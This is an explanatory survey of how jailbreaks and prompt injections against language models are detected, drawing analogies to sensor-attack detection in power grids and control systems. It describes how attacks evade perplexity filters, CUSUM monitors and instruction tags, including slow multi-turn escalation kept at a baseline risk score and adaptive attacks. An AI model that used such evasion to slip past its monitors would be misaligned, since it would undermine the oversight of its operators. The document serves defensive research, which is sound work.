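*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter could send the same words. The question is then equally probable from either person, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that the sender is a shoplifter. If one in a thousand people who send it is a shoplifter, the best estimate after reading it is still one in a thousand. A better detector can't solve this, so the company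 that runs the model has to decide whether the answer is acceptable given everyone who is likely to ask.

Researchers who build detectors run into this problem when they choose harmless prompts to test them on. JailbreakBench, a standard test collection, includes a request for an email asking someone for their login details, and labels the request harmless. Both a company's IT department and a fraudster might need such an email. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports on a detector that uses trends in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at an intermediate layer of a model. The detector separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less well when the harmless ones came from JailbreakBench than when they came from everyday conversations. A detector's score therefore depends heavily on which harmless prompts researchers choose for the test.

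Many jailbreaks look unlike honest prompts. Few honest users would send the hundreds of invented exchanges in a many-shot attack, so a monitor could in principle detect one from its text. An attacker could make the prompt look more ordinary, but this might make it less effective, as in the trade-off that Bai and colleagues found.

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence of such a trade-off. An automated search for prompts that would jailbreak Llama 2 usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps. When the search also had to keep the model's output probabilities close to those for harmless prompts, it never succeeded within 500 steps.

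This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one old model and one search method, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such prompt exists. The ordinary attacks also had divergences of 0.2 to 0.5, inside the range of 0.03 to 0.62 for individual harmless prompts, so a threshold on divergence alone wouldn't have caught them. Other single statistics can also be easy to evade. For example, a language model predicted the fluent attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) at least as well as it predicted ordinary prompts.

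A defender would need to know the probability of every prompt honest users might send to apply the measure of Bai and colleagues to prompts. The Kalman filter's equations give the corresponding distribution for residuals, which in the heated room has a mean of 0 and a variance of 8. For prompts, the defender has only samples of past traffic, and honest users keep asking new things. The defender can therefore measure how well an attack evades a particular detector, but can't calculate how well it would evade the best possible one.

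### Attacks that a filter has no time to find

The limits so far come from missing information. No amount of computing power would help with the shopkeeper's question, because the text doesn't contain the answer. A detector can also fail when the evidence is in the text but it can't extract that evidence in time.

Many companies put a language model behind a *filter*, a smaller and faster program that blocks dangerous prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters can't protect every model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a way of generating harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

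The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, a cryptographic method for sealing a message quickly so that opening it takes a fixed amount of computation, however many computers work on it in parallel. If the model has time to open the message and the filter doesn't, the filter can judge only an innocent-looking prompt. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved.

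A filter with as much computing power as the model would escape this limit. But Ball and colleagues point out that the company would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and if it could do that, it might as well use the filter in place of the model. They also prove that even filters much more powerful than the model can fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker. Checking the model's answers instead of its prompts doesn't always help, because it may be very hard to tell whether an answer, such as a complicated business plan, would do harm.

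It is less clear how much this matters for real products. The models in the proof are artificial, since they check every prompt for a hidden message and follow it if they find one. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* reports that jailbreaks will always exist if safety gets less computation than capability. The theorem supports the narrower conclusion that a fast filter can't protect every possible model. It doesn't show which existing models are beyond protection.

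The limit also applies only to filters that have no access to the model's internals, whereas a company can read its own model's activations. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tries to extend the limit to probes. It describes a model that misbehaves only on inputs selected by a cryptographic function, so a probe that could predict those inputs would break the function. However, the proof treats the function as a black box, and the paper leaves the case of a monitor that can inspect the function's workings as a conjecture.

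### What language lacks

In a power grid, physical laws relate the measurements to one another. To fake a change in the voltage angle at one bus, an attacker must alter the readings from the meters on every line connected to that bus by the amounts H determines. The attacker therefore usually needed to alter about ten meters instead of one, and a mistake in any of them would leave a residual.

No equation specifies what else a message must contain if its writer is a nurse. A nurse probably knows some drug names and writes in a certain way, and a language model learns such regularities in training, but plenty of real nurses don't fit them. One false sentence can therefore change the model's estimate of the writer without conflicting with anything else in the prompt. Without an equation, the attacker can't calculate a perfect forgery as the attacker of a grid can. This matters less if the attacker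 can try one prompt after another and see what works.

A user who lies about their identity or purpose also controls nearly all the evidence about it, like the attacker with all three sensors. Prompt injection is usually easier to detect, because the attacker writes only a web page or an email, while the system prompt and the user's request are still genuine. If the user asked for a restaurant recommendation and the page contains an instruction to forward emails, the mismatch between the request and the instruction is something like a residual.

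The model still has to detect the conflict itself, and sometimes there is none. If a user asks an agent to do whatever tasks are listed on a shared page, and an attacker adds a task to forward an email, a colleague could have written the same line.

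## Can a detector catch an attack from surprising text or from a slow build-up?

A monitor can look for injected instructions that clash with the rest of the context. Sometimes a single passage reveals the attack, as the forged reading of 30 degrees did in the heated room. In other attacks, every passage looks almost normal and only the whole sequence is suspicious. Control engineers test individual residuals to catch an obvious forgery and keep a running total of them to catch a gradual one. Researchers have adapted both methods to text.

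### Perplexity as the residual

In a language model, the surprise of a token corresponds to the residual. A prompt's *perplexity* is the exponential of its average surprise per token. If the model gave every token in the prompt a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens at each step.

In 2023, well-known automated attacks added strings of near-gibberish to a harmful request, so perplexity was a natural thing to test. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, and a version that checks short windows of the prompt. Windows help because averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a surprise of 3 each and 20 strange ones with a surprise of 9 each. The whole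 prompt has a perplexity of about 37, not far above the 20 of the ordinary part, but a window containing only the strange tokens has a perplexity of about 8,100.

These filters still catch unreadable attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter screened emails that Google's Gemini models had retrieved. It worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. Fluent prompts pass because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a harmful request can use predictable words.

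Perplexity is also a cruder test than the one in the heated room, because it doesn't account for how much surprise is normal. A harmless prompt that is noisy or in an unusual language can score as high as an attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 attacks from five automated methods, several of them designed to produce fluent text, and picked 1,012 harmless questions with a similar spread of perplexity. On six models, perplexity separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51, no better than guessing. They chose the questions to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often real users write harmless prompts that score as high as attacks.

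### A running total of evidence

If each observation is only slightly suspicious, a detector has to combine them. Averaging works poorly because it doesn't measure persistence. As Corll pointed out in *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), 20 equally suspicious turns have the same average score as one. A sum works better, but it's unclear where to start adding because the start of the attack is unknown. The statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954 called *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum.

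Let f₀ be the probability of an observation in normal operation and f₁ its probability during an attack. Each observation contributes log(f₁/f₀), which is positive if an attack explains the observation better. If the attack began at observation k, the evidence for it is the sum of the contributions from k onwards. CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum. A detector doesn't have to try them all, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains in applying CUSUM to a model's reasoning steps. It can update a single number instead:

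new total = max(0, old total + new contribution)

The rule keeps the old total if it is positive, but replaces a negative total with zero and starts again, because a negative total would only lower the sum. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. A CUSUM set to detect a steady residual of 2 degrees would catch the slow drift that the heated room's alarm missed, because each forged reading adds 0.25 and the twelfth brings the total to 3.

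Gupta and colleagues adapted CUSUM to sensor attacks, in which one forged reading affects the residuals that follow it. For high thresholds, and under some technical conditions, a threshold of b gives an average of at least e^b readings between false alarms, while the delay in catching an attack grows in proportion to b. Raising the threshold from 6 to 12 roughly doubles the delay but raises the guaranteed average gap between false alarms from about 400 readings to about 160,000.

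Nobody can write down f₀ and f₁ for a conversation. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, train a classifier instead. On each turn it produces a risk score, r, between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the model will probably comply with a harmful request. They convert the score to log-odds, Λ = log(r/(1 − r)), and subtract κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations:

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + Λ_t − κ), with G_0 = 0

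Here is the total for three invented conversations, with the threshold at 3:

| Conversation | Λ − κ on each turn | G₁ | G₂ | G₃ | G₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady attack | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Attack that stays at the baseline | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One suspicious turn | 1.5, −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The steady attack sets off the alarm on turn 4. The attack that stays at the baseline never does, however long it continues.

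In normal operation, a true log-likelihood ratio is negative on average, which keeps pulling the total back to zero. With this choice of κ, however, Λ − κ averages zero in harmless conversations, so chance fluctuations alone should eventually push the total over any threshold if the conversation is long enough. The conversations in SafeDream's main test averaged about five turns, which is probably too short for this problem to show.

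### Changes along a single prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues use CUSUM within one prompt. Before each token, they calculate the model's *entropy*, the average surprise of the next token under the model's predicted probabilities. Their baseline is the median entropy over the system prompt, and CUSUM adds up how far the entropy rises above it during the user's message. In an ordinary message, the total keeps returning to zero. An automatically generated attack string often keeps the entropy raised, so the total climbs.

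Entropy would be useless for detecting forged readings in a Kalman filter because the filter's uncertainty doesn't depend on the readings, whereas a language model's uncertainty depends on the text the model has just read.

On the six models, the entropy detector's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The best windowed perplexity filter for each model scored between 0.77 and 0.91, and it beat the entropy detector on one model. When the entropy detector raised an alarm on an attack against Llama 2 7B, the alarm always came inside the added string, so a company could in principle remove the string and keep the rest of the prompt.

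Most of the improvement came from the running total. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues fed CUSUM the surprise at each token instead of the entropy, the AUROC on Llama 2 7B rose from 0.88 to 0.92. Using only the most surprising token gave 0.78. However, CUSUM's guarantees don't apply here, because neither signal is a log-likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens aren't independent. The experiments also covered only strings added to the end of a user's request, not instructions hidden in web pages.

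### SafeDream

Yan and colleagues look for a build-up across the turns of a conversation, in which an attacker starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards a harmful one. They built SafeDream for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024.

On each turn, SafeDream takes 3,584 activations from one layer of the model and compresses them to 69 numbers, which Yan and colleagues call the safety state. Five of the numbers measure the activations along directions that earlier researchers had linked to refusing requests. SafeDream learns how to compute the other 64 during training. The classifier turns the safety state into a risk score, and CUSUM adds up the scores.

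A small transformer also learns to predict the next safety state from the earlier ones and the user's next message. When the CUSUM total is just below the threshold, SafeDream uses it to simulate eight three-turn futures in which the user continues with messages drawn from known attacks, and eight in which the messages come from harmless conversations. If the attack futures raise the total much more than the harmless ones do, SafeDream raises the alarm early. Unlike a Kalman filter, which compares its predicted state with the next reading, SafeDream uses its predictions only to look ahead.

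Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three collections of attacks. One, *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), has 4,053 conversations of 3 to 10 turns in Chinese and English. People wrote the user's turns, following seven attack strategies. Across the three collections, SafeDream had an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.915, caught 89–92% of attacks, and raised false alarms in 6.6–8.0% of harmless conversations. On average, the alarm came 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied.

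On average, five filters that judge each turn separately raised their alarms after the model had complied. The strongest alternative, TARS, retrains the model. It gave only 0.31 to 0.55 turns of warning, but had a lower false alarm rate of 4.2–5.9%.

The warning time depends heavily on what counts as complying. Yan and colleagues measure it from the first reply that at least two of three automatic judges label harmful. If one judge is enough, SafeDream's alarm on the largest collection comes 1.5 turns too late on average, and the other methods they compared on this measure are even later.

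They also removed parts of SafeDream one at a time and repeated the test on the largest collection:

| Version | Attacks caught | False alarms | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| No simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Attack futures only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |
| No CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| No refusal directions | 78.8% | 15.5% | 0.33 |
| No prediction of the next state | 83.0% | 9.8% | 0.30 |

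CUSUM made SafeDream slower and caused it to miss more attacks, but it removed over 40% of the false alarms. A stricter threshold for single turns would also reduce false alarms, and the comparison doesn't show which approach is better. Shuffling the turns reduced the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633, which is clearer evidence that their order matters.

SafeDream needs access to the model's activations, so anyone who can only use a model through an API can't run it. Yan and colleagues tested it on one model and expect that it may need retraining for new families of attack.

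### Asking a model to judge the conversation

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to judge how risky the current message is, whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and whether the last reply might help an attacker. It uses no training or activations. A formula combines the answers into a score and adds a penalty if the score has risen steadily. If the score is high, THRD refuses everything for the rest of the conversation, whereas CUSUM can return to zero after a suspicious turn.

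*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to look for attacks itself. Before each reply, the model checks the conversation for 11 signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then describes an innocent and a hostile interpretation of what the user wants, scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or refuse. This resembles an observer weighing two hypotheses, although the scores are ratings the model generates, not likelihoods.

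Both groups tested their defences against X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents plan a conversation and adapt it to the model's replies. They used different versions of Llama and different sets of requests, so the comparison is only rough:

| | THRD | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming's success rate, before and after | 86.7% → 1.6% | 90.8% → 20.8% |
| Harmless but sensitive requests not fully answered | 16.0% → 18.8% | 7.2% → 6.4% |
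| Cost per turn | About 22 seconds | About 250 to 690 tokens of reasoning |

THRD stopped more of these attacks, but 22 seconds is a long time to wait for a chatbot. TRACE hardly changed how the model treated harmless requests. Across seven attack methods, it cut the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%, while the next best defence cut it only to 31.4%. TRACE was not trained on two of the methods, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time.

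Both sets of results support looking beyond a single turn. More than 70% of X-Teaming's attacks got past THRD's first check, but it caught most of those on the second turn. In attacks, the share of turns where TRACE found signs of manipulation rose from 4% on the first turn to 85% by the seventh, while it found them in almost none of the harmless conversations. But turn order affected THRD much less than SafeDream. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history, the success rate of another attack rose only from 0.7% to 1.3%. The user's requests evidently give a judge that reads the text a lot of information, whatever their order.

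### How many alarms would be real

A detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but raises an alarm in 7.9% of harmless conversations, as SafeDream roughly did. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,890 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

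The log-odds of an attack start at −6.9, and the alarm adds log(0.9/0.079) = 2.4. That brings them to −4.5, still far from even odds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite estimates that 3–10% of the inputs to real services are toxic or unsafe, and they built a test stream in which 4.2% of prompts were attacks. At that rate, about a third of the alarms would be real.

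SafeDream's false alarm rate could also be different in practice. For every attack, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation of similar length on the same topic, so that SafeDream couldn't just learn which topics are dangerous. Most real conversations don't involve dangerous topics, so SafeDream might raise fewer false alarms on them. But it might raise more, because Yan and colleagues replaced any harmless conversation that one of their automatic judges flagged, and real users write stranger things than GPT-4o does.

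Corll tested a formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations with real users. The formula combines a conversation's worst turn, the persistence of its suspicious turns and their variety. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. If one in 1,000 conversations were an attack, about 7% of the alarms would be real. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

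Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Ending 8% of harmless conversations would ruin a product. If an alarm only triggers a slower and more accurate check, a false one wastes a little computing time. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. This avoided 42% of the checks without making detection worse.

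### What a reset discards

In the heated room, genuine readings soon correct the error from one forged reading, so a detector loses little by discarding old evidence. But a language model still has the old text in its context, and in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, nothing resets the log-odds of the target persona.

An attacker might therefore add a little to those log-odds on every turn while keeping the risk score at the harmless average. In the earlier illustration, 36 examples made the bad persona as likely as not. If each example kept the risk score at that average, CUSUM's total would still be zero after all 36. This is an inference from the two formulas, not an experimental result.

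The danger may be smaller for SafeDream than this suggests, because its risk score comes from activations that depend on the whole conversation. If those activations reflect the model's shifting estimate, the risk score should rise as the estimate shifts. THRD and TRACE have no running total to reset, since a model processes the whole conversation again on every turn. They depend on that model detecting gradual change.

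*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for keeping the whole history. Its detector checks whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a method the defender has never seen. For each known method, it measures how far a new prompt's activations are from those of the method's typical attacks, then calculates what share of the method's known attacks are at least as far away. A small share is evidence that the prompt did not come from that method. This evidence adds up over the stream, and the detector raises an alarm when there is enough against every known method.

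A detector that accumulated evidence over the whole stream found 64.8% of the new methods. When the same calculation used only the last ten prompts, it found 37.7%. Another detector with a short memory, designed by Qian and colleagues, found 45.8%. Its advantage is that prompts from before an attacker changes methods no longer affect its decision 12 prompts after the change.

New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Across 11 attack methods, the correlation between the detection rate and the distance from the nearest known method was 0.98. Adding the full-history detector to two existing jailbreak filters still raised the share of otherwise successful attacks that were intercepted, from 39.7% to 49.7% for one filter and from 30.4% to 40.0% for the other. But the streams contained only attacks, so these experiments don't show how often the detector would flag ordinary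 users.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker only needs a prompt that gets past the detector in use, not one that no detector could catch, such as a prompt an honest user might have sent. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* shows this for perplexity filters. When the attack program also aimed for low perplexity, its prompts almost always passed the filter that averages over the whole prompt, but only 20% passed the filter that uses windows.

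In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter separated attacks from natural prompts perfectly until the attackers took the filter into account. The attacks' perplexity then fell well below that of natural prompts. A filter could also flag prompts that are too predictable, but an attacker who knew this could presumably aim for the middle of the range.

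*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly reports that stronger attacks can bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting to each defence. A low success rate for attacks that predate a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence will last.

The tests of the newer detectors were only partly adaptive. SafeDream was tested on existing collections of conversations, so no attacker could react to its alarms. The attacks used to test THRD and TRACE reacted to the model's replies, but they weren't designed to exploit how either defence works. Ma and colleagues warn that attackers could optimise against THRD's prompts and scoring, or spread an attack over a much longer conversation. Miah and colleagues note that someone who knew TRACE's list of manipulation signs could try to avoid them.

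Even without such knowledge, an attacker can keep trying. Miah and colleagues also tested TRACE on Llama 3.1 8B against a program that invents new single-prompt attacks. With TRACE, the program succeeded on 11.7% of harmful requests within three attempts and 38.3% within ten, compared with 67.5% and 90.8% without it.

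## Can the model be given inputs an attacker cannot forge?

Besides improving their detectors, control engineers can make the inputs harder to forge. They can protect some of the sensors, encode the readings before sending them, or add a secret test signal that genuine readings should reflect. All three methods have counterparts for language models.

### Guarding the right meters

A power company can protect a meter with guards, cameras or a tamper-proof communication link. Protecting every meter would be expensive, so the company needs to know which ones to protect. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) proves that guarding a set of meters rules out undetectable attacks exactly when the grid's state is observable from those meters alone.

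The proof starts from the rule that a stealthy attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is the error the attacker wants in the estimate. The attacker can't alter a guarded meter, so the entries of Hc for the guarded meters must be zero, and those meters read the same whether the state is x or x + c. If the state is observable from the guarded meters, two different states can't produce the same readings on them, so c is zero and the attack does nothing. If it isn't, some nonzero c leaves every guarded reading unchanged, and the attacker can introduce that error by altering the remaining meters.

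It matters which meters the company guards, as well as how many. Bi and Zhang give an example with five buses and six meters. Bus 1 is the reference, with an angle of zero, so four angles are unknown. Four of the meters each measure the flow along one line, which in this example equals the difference between the angles at its ends. These lines form a chain from bus 1 to 2, 4, 5 and 3. If the company guards those four meters, it can start from bus 1 and work out each angle in turn, so an attacker who controls the other two meters can't do undetectable damage.

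Suppose the company instead leaves the last meter in the chain unguarded and guards the meter for power entering the grid at bus 4. That reading adds no information, because the company could already calculate it from the flows on either side of bus 4. The company still guards four meters, but none of their readings depends on the angle at bus 3, so an attacker can alter two other readings and shift the company's estimate of that angle by any amount.

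Full protection requires at least as many guarded meters as there are unknowns, which can mean several hundred in a large grid. A company with less money can protect its most important buses first. In the example, guarding the meter between buses 1 and 2 is enough to protect bus 2. The protection works even if the attacker knows the grid's equations and which meters are guarded, as long as they can't tamper with those meters.

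Trustworthy sensors also help against attacks that the usual alarm misses. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (Chattopadhyay and Mitra, 2018) describes an attack that reverses the sign of every residual, so that +2 becomes −2. The squared residuals don't change, so the alarm doesn't go off, even though each reading pushes the estimate the wrong way. An earlier detector catches this attack by comparing the suspect sensors with a few that are known to be safe, but Chattopadhyay and Mitra consider it restrictive to assume that there are any known safe sensors.

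In a prompt injection attack, the attacker can't write to the system prompt or an innocent user's message, so these two inputs are something like guarded meters. If they determine the task, the condition in Bi and Zhang's theorem roughly holds, and an agent that took instructions only from them would be safe from commands in a web page.

The condition fails if the user asks the agent to do whatever a shared page lists. It also fails for most jailbreaks, because in those the user is the attacker.

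### Keeping commands off the voice line

Language models receive trusted and untrusted text through the same channel, and telephone companies once had a similar problem. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* recounts that in the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but callers' voices and the commands to the switches would still share a path. Telephone companies eventually moved the commands to a separate signalling network, which callers couldn't reach by playing tones into a phone.

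In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, which keeps all inputs in one channel and trains the model to rank them by role. OpenAI later added a role for application developers between system and user. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) state the rule precisely. It starts with every possible reply and goes through the roles from highest priority to lowest, keeping only the replies that satisfy each role's instructions. If no replies would remain, that role's instructions are ignored.

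Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow this rule. They chose easy tasks, such as withholding a password, so that a short program could grade each reply and a failure would usually mean the model had followed the wrong instruction. A second model wrote attack messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised them. Some requests only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure.

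| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priority, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Correct priority against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Correct priority when system and developer conflict | 86% | 86% |
| Preferred to an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss in ordinary use, but attackers who adapted to the defense still succeeded about one time in eight, which is often enough to make an attack worth trying.

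Another approach from 2024, *structured queries*, relies more on the software, which puts instructions and data in separate fields, marks each field with reserved tokens, and removes any copies of those tokens from the data. Developers then train the model to follow only the instructions in the instruction field.

Reserved tokens authenticate text to the software. If a user types something that looks like a role tag, the software can treat it as ordinary characters, so a real tag can only have come from the provider. But the model doesn't check tags this way, and Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh them, so an attacker who can't forge a tag can forge the style instead. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly calls delimiters and role labels useful, but concludes that "they do not create a hard security boundary".

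Good test scores don't prove that a model respects the boundary, either. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an injection by tracking where the text came from or by recognising a common type of attack from training. Recognition is much less likely to work on a new attack. GPT-5-Mini's improvement against human attackers suggests that it learned more than a list of known tricks, but the test can't show whether it learned to track sources.

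### Giving data a different form

Tracking sources might be easier for a model if data differed from instructions at the first step of the computation. Normally, a model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which is the same whoever wrote the token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embeddings of data by splitting each list into pairs and rotating every pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The software decides which embeddings to rotate based on where the text came from, and nothing written in a web page can change that.

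Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six small open models with this rotation on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models with reserved tokens and a prompt that explained which part was data. On average, rotation reduced the success rate of injected instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45% to 36% on another, with results in between on two more. Results varied by model, and a small Llama model became slightly more vulnerable on the second set. Rotation helped less against attacks by the user, whose success rate fell by about nine percentage points on two sets of tests and hardly at all on two others.

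The rotation itself seems to cause the improvement. When the injected words were left unrotated, the model followed them almost twice as often. An earlier method, which adds a learned vector to each data embedding instead of rotating it, gave almost no protection on average. With either method, probes could perfectly separate instructions from data at the first layer, but with the earlier method the distinction weakened in later layers.

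Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model of the usual design can guarantee this separation. Suppose a classifier has to decide from a model's internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted, and half of the text is. Its lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. If TV is 0.9, even the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time.

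This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because Pant and colleagues only assume that the distributions overlap for activations, which also depend on the surrounding text, including the tags. The distributions certainly overlap for single tokens, since "the" has the same embedding in a system prompt and in a web page. The rotated models avoid this single-token problem but still follow some injections, which may be another case of the knowledge–action gap.

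Pant and colleagues also make the familiar argument that training can't cover every way of wording a request. They therefore recommend designs that enforce the separation between trusted and untrusted text. One processes the two in separate networks that interact only through a restricted interface. Another blocks untrusted text from the parts of the model that make decisions. A third has a separate program authorise the agent's actions. These designs are closer to the telephone companies' solution than a tag is, and like guarded meters, they don't depend on a secret.

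### A secret code for the readings

A company that can't guard its communication links can encode the data it sends over them. In *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2016) have the sensors multiply their readings by a secret matrix, Σ, before sending them. The control room then multiplies whatever arrives by the inverse, Σ⁻¹. Genuine readings come out unchanged, but if an attacker adds *a* to the encoded readings, the decoded readings contain an error of Σ⁻¹*a* rather than *a*.

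For example, suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10, and ignore noise. An attacker who adds 3 to both readings leaves no residual. Now let the secret code be a rotation by 90 degrees, which sends the pair (x, y) as (−y, x):

| | No code | Secret rotation |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Numbers sent | 10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| After the attacker adds 3 to each | 13, 13 | −7, 13 |
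| After decoding | 13, 13 | 13, 7 |
| Estimate (the average) | 13 | 10 |
| Residuals | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |

The attack was stealthy because it moved both readings together. After decoding, the attack moves them in opposite directions, so the whole error appears in the residuals and the estimate stays correct. Other angles would leave some of the error in the estimate but would still produce a residual. A code that only doubled each number would not expose the attack, because the decoded readings would both be 11.5 and still agree.

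Miao and colleagues prove a general version for systems in which a stealthy attack could make the estimation error grow without limit. If the matrix changes the direction of the attacker's addition, the residual also grows without limit and eventually triggers the alarm. A suitable rotation always exists if there are at least two sensors.

The matrix must stay secret, but an attacker who can eavesdrop on the sensors and the control commands can gradually estimate it. In a simulation with two sensors, an attack that ignored the code stayed hidden for 12 seconds. After eavesdropping for 20 seconds, the attacker could stay hidden for 50 seconds. The defence is to keep changing the matrix. The sensors and the control room can do this together if they share a secret random number generator. Keeping the generator secret is about as realistic as keeping an encryption key secret, and Miao and colleagues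 recommend the method mainly because it needs less computing than encrypting every reading.

Developers do something that looks similar with text. They may enclose a web page between random strings that an outsider couldn't guess, or put a special character between the page's words, and then tell the model that anything marked this way is data. A string is easy to keep secret because the software can choose a new one for every request, after the attacker has written the page. A secret string also prevents the attacker from forging the marker that ends the data.

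However, Miao and colleagues assume that nobody has corrupted the readings before the sensors encode them. An injected web page is already corrupt when the software fetches it, like the reading from a thermometer with a cooler beside it. The software marks the injected command in the same way as the genuine sentences, and the model can read both because no inverse matrix garbles the command. A code like the one in the table would protect a page only from tampering on its way to the agent, which ordinary web encryption already prevents.

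The markings are therefore only labels, and they work only to the extent that the model follows them. The rotation used by Zverev and colleagues is the same operation as the rotation in the table, but it is also a label, because nothing reverses it before the model reads the text. It can be public because an attacker cannot remove it.

### Test signals and replayed readings

An attacker may not need to invent readings. They could record an hour of thermometer readings from the heated room on a quiet day, then play them back while cooling the room. Engineers call this a *replay attack*. The residuals are about the right size and vary naturally because the recorded readings were once genuine.

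The computer can expose the recording by turning up the heater in short bursts at random moments. Suppose each burst should warm the room by 2 degrees. The filter predicts the rise and a live thermometer shows it, but a recording doesn't, so the residual averages −2. A single residual of that size is not unusual, but the CUSUM test's running total would reach about 3 after 12 bursts, as it did for the slow drift.

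The attacker must not know when the bursts will come, which is easy to arrange. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this secrecy doesn't help against an attacker who understands the system well enough. In a linear system, the effects of different causes add up, so the output during an attack is the response to the attack plus the response to the test signal. Suppose the attack alone would produce the same output as some normal operation. Adding the test signal changes both outputs by the same amount, so they remain identical.

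For example, suppose an attacker secretly cools the room by 5 degrees and adds 5 to every thermometer reading. The room is at 15 degrees and the thermometer reads 20. When a burst warms the room to 17, the thermometer reads 22, as it should. The attacker has to know exactly how much the cooler lowers the temperature but doesn't need to know about the bursts. A replay attack fails because it replaces the live readings with recorded ones, which don't show the response to the burst.

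Miao and colleagues prove a similar result for stealthy forged readings sent to a Kalman filter with the standard alarm. Unlike a test signal, their secret matrix changes the effect of what the attacker adds, so it can expose these attacks.

### Checking whether the model still follows orders

*Known-answer detection* applies the idea of a test signal to language models. Before an application uses a web page, it gives the page to a second model with an instruction to repeat a random string, the *secret key*, and ignore the rest. If the reply doesn't contain the key, the second model has probably followed a command in the page instead, just as a missing rise in temperature suggests a replay attack.

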